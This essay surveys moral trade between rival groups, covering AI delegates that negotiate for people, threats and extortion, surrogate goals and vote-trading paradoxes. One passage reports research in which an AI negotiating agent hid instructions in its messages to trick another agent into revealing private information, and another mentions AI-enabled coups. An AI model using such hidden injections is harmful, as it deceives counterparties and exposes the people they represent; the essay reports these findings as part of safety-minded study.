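Rapid growth is one possible cause of unequal power. In August 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but not if growth keeps accelerating. Suppose two countries follow the same path and one is a year behind. While output doubles every year, the leader is always twice as large. If growth speeds up until output rises tenfold in a year, the same one-year lead makes the leader ten times as large.

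The first claims on space could have a similar effect. MacAskill, quoted by Goldstein and Salib, warned in 2025 that space resources may in practice be allocated by "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab them would hold them indefinitely.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes several other ways power could become concentrated. A small group inside an AI company, a government or both could use AI to stage a coup and make its rule permanent. Automation could also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, a much smaller group. If one country came to dominate the world, power could end up with its citizens or only with its rulers.

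Each of these would tend to reduce the number of value systems with any bargaining power. A group that has no resources and can't resist has a fallback of zero. Like B in the last row of the table, it can expect a deal worth nothing unless the stronger side cares about the group.

Widely shared power is also risky, because a majority could ban trades or outlaw the goods a minority wants to buy. Forethought points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might regard as the best goods money can buy. A future majority might outlaw whatever a minority valued most, however much the minority offered for it.

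### How many value systems should hold power?

*The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for the future is between 10,000 and a million, assuming they differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen people do today. Forethought suspects the true figure is higher, since the estimate ignores other reasons to spread power, such as fairness and the kind of people who seize it.

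Part of the case rests on the chance of including someone with rare and valuable aims. Forethought imagines "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, and rivals, who want the same distant resources for an incompatible purpose. Everyone else is easygoing and content with the Milky Way. In an auction of space, this majority would bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals would divide the cheap, distant ones.

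Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 1,000 powerholders will probably include neither, and on average the future achieves about 9 percent of its possible value. With 10,000 powerholders the average is about 43 percent, and with 100,000 or more it is very close to 50 percent. The result depends heavily on how rare bodhisattvas are, and Forethought puts their frequency anywhere between one person in four and one in a million.

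Moral public goods are also easier to fund when there are more powerholders, because more people can share the cost. Forethought expects this benefit to keep growing until there are about a million powerholders.

A varied group of powerholders may also think better about their values than a single one would. A lone dictator could end up surrounded by people who depend on him and AI systems that flatter him, with no equal to argue with. Increasing the number of powerholders from one to between 10 and 100 would probably provide most of this benefit. A larger group would make it more likely that someone takes up a rare moral view that others would come to accept.

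Forethought also considers a reason to limit the number of powerholders: some might be "destroyers", who could each ruin everything alone. A destroyer might start a wasteful race through space, or threaten to trigger a physical catastrophe unless others gave in. In the model, if between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. Forethought doubts that one actor could do so much damage, partly because the others could demand binding assurances before letting anyone leave the solar system.

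These numbers are based on guesses, as Forethought acknowledges, and they measure how good the future would be rather than how peaceful. The essay accepts that moral diversity makes conflict more likely, but it models only the danger of a lone destroyer. It leaves out a war between two large alliances of otherwise reasonable people, which is the danger that matters most for peace among rival powers.

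The assumption about how much powerholders differ also matters. A thousand employees who seized power together at one AI company would probably have much more similar values than a thousand strangers. Forethought therefore considers it more important to prevent coups by small groups than to prevent a gradual rise in inequality that still leaves power with many different people.

Having more powerholders also helps weak groups, which the two-party table can't show. If A is the only possible partner, B has to accept A's terms or fight. If several others want what B can offer, B can turn to one of them instead, as long as they don't collude.

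### When AI delegates do the bargaining

Power affects a deal by changing what each side would get without one, but a party can also get better terms by bargaining more skilfully. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each would get 5 points without a deal. If A's delegate were far more skilful, it could push B from 9 points down to just over 5 while raising A's score only from 9 to about 9.4, so poor representation could hurt B far more than it helped A.

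Several recent experiments have tested whether people with better AI models get better deals. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees for *Project Deal* (2026). Its model Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent with $100 to spend then traded for them without checking back. The agents negotiated in four separate versions of the same market. The employees exchanged goods only in one version, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

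Every agent in that market ran on Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In two other versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Haiku 4.5, and nobody knew which model they had. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

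The people who did worse don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to show that people can't tell the difference. But a customer with a weak delegate may have no obvious reason to complain or switch, so we can't count on competition to correct the disadvantage.

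*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) measured the gap between stronger and weaker AI agents in simulated sales of cars, houses and electronics. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and nine models each played both roles. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, played both sides, the buyer got about 6 percent off the retail price. Compared with that baseline, weaker models facing DeepSeek-R1 received 9.5 percent less on average as sellers and paid 1 to 2 percent more as buyers.

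Weak models also ignored their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, bought above its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, most often when the budget was low. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who rely on a small model on their own device while merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. These models are now old, but the gap between newer ones could be just as large.

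However, a stronger model doesn't always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who didn't. Stronger models created more joint value and made fewer serious mistakes. The weakest accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

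How the models divided the gains depended more on which company had made them than on how capable they were. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer took an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. When Qwen's most capable model sold to other companies' best models, it kept only 27 percent. Within OpenAI's family, though, the stronger model got slightly better terms. Anthropic's experiment compared only its own models, so it couldn't have detected differences between companies.

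### The effect of instructions

A person with a good model can still lose out by giving it poor instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) found large differences in what it calls machine fluency, the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue what the person wants. The paper describes these differences as a possible new source of inequality.

Anthropic's results suggest that the choice of model matters more than the instructions it receives. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees from six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model made more difference.

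According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book market. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that every participant would get one.

Liang and Xu found a much larger effect from telling each agent how patient both sides were. In classic bargaining theory, the party that loses less by waiting gets a larger share. The patience settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the agents divided the gains. A company can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost the company little, even when delay is expensive. The large effect is not very surprising, since both agents knew the stated patience of both sides and the theory predicts that they will act on it.

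In Project Swap, the agents' main weakness was how little they knew about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, agents correctly predicted which of two books their owners would prefer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but a delegate that made as many mistakes about a group's moral priorities could easily trade away something important.

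All of these experiments involved ordinary goods or contracts, and either side could walk away. Moral trade may make a bad deal even harder to notice. Someone who sells a bike too cheaply can look up what similar bikes sell for, but there is no price list for protecting a forest or giving up a claim to a galaxy.

A skilful agent may also use dishonest methods. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent hid instructions in its messages to trick the other into revealing private information. A group whose agent was tricked this way could do worse in later negotiations too, because the other side might know how little it would accept.

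### Can markets and voters undo a head start?

Goldstein and Salib think Forethought is too worried about who gets resources first. They compare its argument to Marx's prediction that early industrial wealth would pile up in a few hands until capitalism fell into crisis. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

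In their account, trade moves resources towards whoever can make the most valuable use of them, regardless of who owned them first. An owner who holds out for a better price gives others a reason to invent substitutes. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. They therefore accept even a "seizers keepers" rule for space, provided it divides space into medium-sized pieces with clear property rights. They expect common ownership to weaken the incentive to use resources well, and division into very small pieces to let minor owners block useful projects.

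They also question the claim that groups with linear values have little to trade. One civilisation could specialise in faster spacecraft and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain from exchanging discoveries, because the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Even a much less advanced civilisation could take part by specialising in whatever it was least bad at. These would mostly be regular trades in Ord's sense, since they don't depend on moral disagreement, but they could still give rivals a reason to keep the peace.

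Goldstein and Salib rely mainly on voters to protect people who lose their jobs to AI. If most people lost their income, a majority would want redistribution and could vote for it. Even if a single private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Ordinary people would then remain the economy's main customers, so their wishes would still shape what it produced.

The historical examples are weaker evidence about the distribution of wealth than about the control of resources. In a market, a galaxy can pass from someone who uses it poorly to someone who uses it better, but the first owner is paid for it. Someone who seized every galaxy and sold them all would end up with most of what the buyers had, while people with nothing to offer would still have nothing. Goldstein and Salib accept that an efficient market can leave wealth badly distributed, which is why their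 argument also relies on taxes and transfers.

Taxes work only if someone can collect them. Standard Oil broke up in 1911 because the Supreme Court ordered it to, and the company had no army to resist the order. The law set the fallback for bargaining. If no deal was made, everyone kept their legal property and the government kept its power to enforce the rules. If A can take everything B has without losing anything, the fallback is the last row of the table. A then has no need to buy from B, and B's skills protect it only if A can't replace them or force B to use them.

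Goldstein and Salib argue that such dominance is unlikely. Elections, divided government and individual rights exist to prevent it, and no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic control of the world. They see no obvious path to such control if advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies. But these safeguards work inside a country. Chinese voters can't tax an American company, and neither country's voters can remove the other's government.

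Even inside a country, the answer depends on who controls the AI. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics might work very differently if a government owned a single dominant system than if many people owned systems almost as good as the best one. They also warn that if AI systems could vote, whoever could afford the most computers could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that simply serve a particular person, and capping other AI systems' total share of votes.

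The argument is therefore strongest against gradual inequality, in which automation makes some people much richer while courts and elections still work. It offers little protection once a group has carried out a successful coup or a country can easily conquer the others.

### Guaranteed shares and equal delegates

A guaranteed minimum share would give weak groups something to trade with. Suppose A is certain to win any contest, but an enforceable rule guarantees every group at least a tenth of each issue. Without a deal, A would get 9 points and B would get 1, the same as if A had a 90 percent chance of winning. Nash's rule then gives B 5 points instead of none. A guarantee of 18 percent would be enough to give B the full 9. When groups have very different priorities, a modest guarantee can bring a weak group several times the guaranteed share.

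A guarantee would lower A's score only slightly, from 10 points to about 9.4 if the guaranteed share is 10 percent and to 9 if it is 18 percent. But the share would not be guaranteed if A could take it back at any time, so the groups would have to agree on it and protect it before A became dominant.

The size of each share also matters. MacAskill has raised the possibility, without endorsing it, of dividing space equally among all people, present and future. Goldstein and Salib's objection to fragmentation applies here, since anyone who wanted to use a whole galaxy might have to bargain with billions of owners. Minimum shares for a few hundred large groups would mostly avoid this problem, but members of each group would have to trust whoever managed their share.

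Equal access to AI delegates would help with a different problem. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone a basic level of service, as Krier suggests, and to certify agents so that each negotiates only with others of similar ability. It says that neither is likely to be an easy solution, but that AI agents could also reduce some existing inequalities, such as online platforms' power over their users.

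Matching agents by ability would be awkward for moral trade, because the best partner for a poor group may be a rich one with a much better agent. Even with a basic service, some people would be better at instructing it than others. And people may not use a good delegate even when they have one. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. Groups gained significantly more in total only when they could let the AI act for them, but just 19 percent of participants preferred this option. More than twice as many preferred an AI adviser, but they lost much of the benefit when they changed or ignored its suggestions.

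A simpler safeguard is to check each deal before the delegate accepts it. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, which would have caught the contracts that lost money. A group could similarly forbid its delegate to accept anything worse than the fallback. This would prevent the worst mistakes but not a deal that gave the other side nearly all the gains. An independent organisation could look for such deals by rerunning the negotiation with the two sides' models swapped, much as Anthropic did with its parallel markets, and seeing whether the terms changed.

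Developers could also agree on rules of conduct for delegates. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers combine loyalty to a client with concern for a fair result, and is working on norms for negotiations between models. Some of Anthropic's agents have already made concessions for the benefit of the whole group. But if tougher agents get even slightly better terms, each side has a reason to use one, so the rules would probably have to bind both sides.

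Equal delegates also do not change the balance of power. Even if A and B used the same model and instructed it equally well, B would still get only 2.5 points when A had a 95 percent chance of winning.

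## What keeps bargaining from turning into extortion?

A group can get better terms by making a breakdown in talks worse for the other side, even if it becomes no better at fighting. Moral trade is vulnerable to this tactic because each side has to reveal what it cares about most, and the other side can then threaten those things.

### Offers and threats

An offer and a threat can use almost the same words, but they differ in what happens if the other person declines. If Paul offers to give up meat in return for Victoria's donations and she declines, she is no worse off than if he had never spoken. If he says he will buy a hundred hens and starve them unless she donates, declining leaves her worse off than if he had said nothing. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threatened act as one that the threatener would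 otherwise have no interest in. This suggests a rough test, which is whether Paul would do the same thing if Victoria could never find out. He would still eat meat, but he wouldn't starve the hens.

Bargaining is harder to distinguish from extortion when someone asks for money to stop something he already does. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner shouldn't be beating anyone.

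In ordinary trade, property law usually settles which comparison to use, but the parties to a moral trade may disagree about it. Suppose a group runs painful experiments on digital minds, which it regards as ordinary software, and asks for a galaxy in return for stopping. It thinks it is giving up something it has every right to do, while a group that believes the minds suffer will see a ransom demand. The two groups can still make a deal that both prefer, as long as they agree that the experiments would otherwise continue. But the second group may be unable to tell whether the first started the experiments for their scientific results or to get the galaxy. Baumann writes in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that training AI systems to detect threats may be a critical problem, and that threats are quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade.

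### Doing harm for the sake of payment

Like Kaufman, Ord worries that some people might take up eating meat to be paid to stop. He compares this to insurance, which makes people more careless because someone else will pay for the damage. He accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but sees little danger that they would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed those offers did more harm than good.

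This reply assumes that buyers can see the harm. Suppose 400 people in a town eat meat, and a charity picks 100 meat-eaters at random and pays them $500 each to give it up for a year. Other people in the town dislike meat but would eat it for $80. They will start eating it as long as the expected payment is more than $80, which is true until 625 people eat meat and each has a 16 percent chance of being paid. After the charity pays 100 of them to stop, 525 people still eat meat, up from 400 before the offer, but the charity records 100 successes.

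Something similar has happened with industrial gases. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases such as HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that plants in Russia had raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it. The European Union, a major buyer, had already stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013 after similar suspicions about plants elsewhere. Ord would expect such a withdrawal, but it came only after years of payments.

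Buyers may also keep paying when they know about the harm. A group that pays miners to spare its holy mountain encourages them to stake claims on other groups' holy mountains, but those groups suffer for it. Germany's minister feared this kind of precedent when he declined to pay Ecuador to leave its oil in the ground. Once the miners have arrived, paying them may be the best option left, even for a group that wishes it had a reputation for refusing.

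Ord's reply therefore works best for small, repeated deals among buyers who care about the total amount of harm. It does little for a group that faces one enormous threat, because an extortionist can make the threat without waiting for an offer.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which threats play a role. Each party first commits to a threat it will carry out if they fail to agree. The parties then choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if both threats were carried out.

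Suppose A and B are equally strong, so each has a fallback of 5 and they would agree on 9 points each. A now finds an act that would cost it 1 point and lower B's fallback from 5 to −50. If A commits to this act, the fallback becomes 4 for A and −50 for B. If A also demands a share *s* of the second issue, the product of the gains is

(5 + *s*) × (59 − 9*s*)

This is largest when *s* is 7/9, which gives A about 9.8 points and B 2. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A gets 4 and B gets −50. B therefore accepts, although it would have been better off with no deal and no threat.

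Only a severe threat improves A's terms here, because B loses nine points for every point A gains. If the act lowered B's fallback only to −36, Nash's rule would still give each group 9 points. At −54, A would get everything. If the groups gave their main issues 7 points instead of 9, A's terms would improve as soon as B's fallback fell below zero. Differences in priorities therefore give some protection against threats, as they do against unequal power.

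If B can make the same threat, each side does better by threatening, whatever the other does:

| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | A 9, B 9 | A 2, B 9.8 |
| A threatens | A 9.8, B 2 | A 9, B 9 |

When both sides threaten, each gets 9 points from a deal, the same as if neither had, but what each gets if talks fail drops from 5 to −51. If talks failed more than one time in 15, both sides would do worse on average than if they had never negotiated.

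A group that refuses on principle to make threats ends up with 2 points, while its less scrupulous partner gets 9.8. Forethought suggests that something similar could happen in the future as a whole, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

In Nash's model nobody carries out a threat, because the parties always agree. In practice B might refuse A's demand, since A would then get 4 points by carrying out the threat and 5 by dropping it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly and can sign contracts than in Nash's one-off setting. The AI systems that might make treaties reliable could also help extortionists,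 because a system that automatically punishes a broken promise could do the same for a refusal to meet a demand.

Firm commitments can also lead to conflict by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of the same resource. If neither can verify the other's commitment before making its own, they may lock in incompatible demands. Either could promise to back down if their demands conflict, but that would give the other a reason to demand more.

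### How much value executed threats could destroy

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in an essay for Forethought that even a small risk of threats being carried out could cancel much of the value of trade. Suppose 99 percent of future resources go to things that holders of a moral view consider good, and 1 percent goes to carrying out threats against what they value. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, the future achieves 98 percent of its possible value. That falls to 49 percent if harm counts 50 times as much, and to zero if it counts 99 times as much.

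Harms could count more heavily than benefits for several reasons. Some views give suffering more weight than happiness, and others set a limit on how good things can get but not on how bad. It may also take fewer resources to create something terrible than something equally good.

The result also depends on how a view combines goods and bads. Suppose that on a bounded view, a future with a million or more flourishing worlds and no bad ones scores the maximum of 100 points. Now suppose that out of a billion worlds, 990 million flourish and 10 million are places of torment that somebody created to carry out threats. If the view subtracts bad worlds from good ones before applying the limit, 980 million are left and the future still scores 100.

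If the view scores goods and bads separately, the good worlds still score only 100. If badness has a matching limit, the bad worlds score −100 and the total is zero. If badness has no limit and every million bad worlds score −100, the bad worlds score −1,000 and the total is −900.

Forethought reaches these conclusions for a future in which executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources:

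| The moral view | Prospect of a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Bounded, weighs goods and bads together, bads not much heavier | Likely |
| Bounded, weighs them together, bads much heavier | Unlikely |
| Bounded, scores them separately | Unlikely, with a total of zero at best and probably below zero if bads have no limit |
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely without good hybrids |
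| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Unlikely |

People with bounded values are the easiest to satisfy through trade, but those who score goods and bads separately are also among the most vulnerable to threats. One flourishing galaxy may give them nearly all the good they want, but no number of extra galaxies will make up for torment elsewhere.

Nobody knows what share of resources threats would use. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the subject in depth, and that little is public because researchers fear that spreading knowledge of threats could encourage people to make threats. They still think we should try hard to prevent them, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

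### Refusing to give in

B could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. A would then gain nothing by threatening, and would put its own deal at risk. A can expect 9 points from an honest bargain, 9.8 if B gives in to a threat, and 4 if B refuses and A carries it out. Threatening is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of refusal is below about 13 percent. If no honest bargain were available and A expected only its fallback of 5, threatening would be worthwhile up to about an 83 percent chance of refusal. So groups that gain a lot from trading have less reason to try extortion.

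But B has to convince A before A commits. Once A has committed, B gets −50 by refusing and 2 by giving in, so each side has a reason to commit first. If both commit, A carries out the threat.

Baumann also warns that a policy of refusal hurts people who rely on threats, which gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts it. They would target whatever the victim really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and thinks firm refusal may still be valuable. A group would also have to recognise threats correctly, because if it treated every hard bargain as extortion, it would refuse deals it should accept.

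### Outlawing threats

Countries forbid blackmail and extortion, and rival groups could try to do the same. Forethought doubts that they would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would last.

The two-issue example suggests that the sides are most likely to agree to ban a threat when both can make it. The ban leaves neither worse off, since they would get 9 points each anyway, and it removes the risk of ending up with −51. If only A can make the threat, a ban leaves A 0.8 points worse off, so B would have to compensate A for agreeing, which is very close to giving in to extortion.

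A ban would also have to define a threat, and the two groups in the digital minds example would disagree about whether the experiments counted as one. Someone would then have to enforce the ban against the strongest group.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal is meant to make threats harmless, not to prevent them. A group gives its AI delegate an extra goal that the group itself doesn't care about, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the delegate cares enough about this goal, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill people. If the delegate refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a useless sphere rather than deaths.

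In the two-issue example, A would threaten an act that would lose A 1 point. B's delegate would rate the act at −50, though B wouldn't mind it. The delegate would still settle for 2 points, so B would lose as much to extortion as before. But if the talks failed, B would actually get 5 points instead of −50. Baumann wants extortionists to do about as well as before, so that they have no reason to punish the group for adopting the goal.

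The main difficulty is convincing the extortionist that the surrogate goal is real. We usually judge what others value by what they do, but the delegate should ignore platinum spheres unless someone threatens to make one, so that it doesn't waste resources on them. Baumann suggests in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that developers might avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect. The extortionist may also secretly know that hurting people takes fewer resources than making spheres. The group could make the surrogate goal a more tempting target, but it would then lose more to extortion.

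Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The model should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

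Explaining the idea to the models worked poorly. Extra training worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which a model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The procedure also disturbed the models' other behaviour least. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and could only give in or refuse. The results suggest that developers can produce the right behaviour in simple cases, but the experiment didn't test whether an extortionist would find that behaviour credible.

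### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the idea with two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each lets a commission of experts decide what to do. If both commissions send troops to claim it, the countries fight a devastating war.

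The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat conflicting unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The commissions then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, two leaders now turn up in the desert without troops instead. The parliaments don't have to agree on how likely war was or what a fair division would be, which is useful for groups with rival moral views.

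*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can help. In its example, two players can each dare or swerve, and Player 2 can also concede, which it would never choose on its own. The players agree to play a symbolic version of the game first and then carry out the actions and payments they have assigned to each result.

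| Result | Original game (Player 1, Player 2) | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Neither player does worse in any row. The agreement can improve the last three rows because conceding gives 8 points to Player 1, who passes some of them to Player 2. If both dare, they draw lots to decide whether they get the original outcome of both daring or that of both swerving.

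The players must be able to commit to all this. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that are easier to police because each side can detect a breach by watching the other's actions. One such commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

Even when a safe improvement exists, the parties may not agree to use it. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a group might demand more if failed talks would do less harm. Suppose two groups could agree to settle failed talks by a simulated war rather than a real one. One of them might then demand 60 percent of a resource instead of 50, and its rival may expect this and refuse the agreement. The groups may also prefer different safe improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt, which is the kind of problem safe improvements were meant to avoid.

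*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) offers a partial answer, using computer programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate when their demands clash. According to the Center, if each side holds certain beliefs about how the other will respond, both prefer to take part, and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. In the two-issue example, this would guarantee B the 2 points it gets by giving in, so B would avoid the −50 outcome but could still be extorted.

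The Center also worries that AI developers could rule out these methods by accident. A developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid its AI from changing goals without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The Center suggests an exception for cases in which the AI can't reach anyone, but the AI would have to judge honestly whether the exception applied.

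## What do trades do to those who are not party to them?

Like safe Pareto improvements, moral trade protects everyone who takes part in the bargaining, but nobody else. In economics, an externality is an effect of a deal on people who had no part in it, such as factory smoke that neighbours breathe. Ord applies the idea to morality. A trade has a negative moral externality if it makes the world worse according to the moral views of people outside it. For example, a third group that wanted to leave most of the cosmos untouched would see the Milky Way deal as vandalism, even if both traders were happy with it.

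### Ord's reasons for optimism

Ord expects the benefits of moral trade to outweigh such harm if people of all views take part, especially since trades also have good side effects. When Paul gives up meat, a Hindu who has never met him may be pleased, and everyone who cares about the poor can welcome Victoria's donations without paying for them.

Ord also considers moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If it is right, a trade could please everyone alive and still make the world worse according to the correct moral view, which perhaps nobody holds. He replies that our views probably cluster near the correct one, so changes that improve the world by our standards will usually improve it by that standard too. If our views were systematically wrong, moral education and strength of will would also make things worse, so it would be odd to blame trade in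 particular.

This is a good answer to the worry that people are wrong about everything, but a weaker one if they are right about most things and badly wrong about one. Suppose fish can suffer, but none of the negotiators think so. Each side will then think it loses nothing by conceding on the treatment of fish, and may do so in return for something trivial.

### When every swap helps the traders and everyone loses

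Vote trading in legislatures is a test of Ord's optimism, since he counts it among the best-known examples of moral trade. A senator who cares intensely about one bill can support several others in return for votes on it. Americans call this logrolling, a word that once described neighbours exchanging labour to clear land. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) found from historical dictionaries that the word became an insult only when people applied it to politics. By the 1960s, however, some scholars had come to admire the practice because it lets people trade influence over issues they care little about for influence over those they care about more.

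Riker and Brams showed that both sides were partly right. In one of their examples, three legislators, here called Lena, Omar and Ruth, vote on six proposals, each of which needs two votes to pass. The table shows how much each proposal is worth to each legislator if it passes. A proposal that fails is worth nothing.

| Proposal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
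| Lena | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ruth | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Every proposal has two supporters, so without trading all six pass and each legislator gets 2 points. But Omar can offer to help Ruth defeat proposal 1 if she helps him defeat proposal 2. Each of them gives up something worth 2 points and avoids a loss of 4. Lena, who valued both proposals at 3, loses 6. The other two pairs then make similar swaps:

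| | Lena | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar and Ruth defeat proposals 1 and 2 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena and Omar also defeat 3 and 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Lena and Ruth also defeat 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each swap gives both traders 2 points and costs the third legislator 6. By the end, each has gained 4 points from two swaps and lost 6 from the swap between the other two. Lena can't protect herself by refusing to trade, because she would then have −4. All three could agree to cancel every swap and go back to 2 points each, but Omar and Ruth would then have the same reason as before to make the first swap.

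Riker and Brams conclude that occasional trading is probably good for society, while systematic trading can make everyone worse off. Ord relies on people of all views taking part, but in Riker and Brams's example everyone ends up worse off because everyone takes part. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that this can happen even when proposals need unanimous support.

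But the result depends on how much the outsiders care. If we change every 3 in the first table to a 1, each legislator starts with −2 points and the same three swaps bring them all up to 0. Each swap still hurts the outsider, but by only 2 points, which is less than the traders gain. Ord's optimism is therefore reasonable when outsiders care less about an issue than the people trading over it do. This may not hold for rival groups, since an issue that two of them treat as minor could be sacred to a third.

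### What later research found

Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, review some sixty years of work and conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient. When legislators trade only in pairs, and only when both gain immediately, the trading always stops, but the result may be worse for everyone. If groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable result that no other result would improve on for every voter, but other sequences may repeat in a cycle.

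Whoever puts the packages together can also do harm. Casella and Macé describe a model by Câmara and Eguia in which each of three voters has a favourite project, worth 3 points to that voter and −2 to each of the others. All three projects would fail in separate votes. A chairperson who wants them all to pass can cut each project in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different projects. The two voters whose projects are in a bill each gain half a point from it, so they pass it, and the third voter loses 2 points. After all three bills pass, every voter is a point worse off than if all the projects had failed. An AI mediator that proposed deals to one pair of groups after another could do the same damage by accident.

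Outsiders who have votes can sometimes defend themselves against a trade by making one of their own. Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, studied vote trading in the laboratory, with 85 students in committees of five. In the simplest version there were two proposals, and without trading the members would have earned 160 points between them. Two members could reverse both results with one swap, which would gain them 57 points and make the other three lose 95. But two of those three could then restore the original results with another swap.

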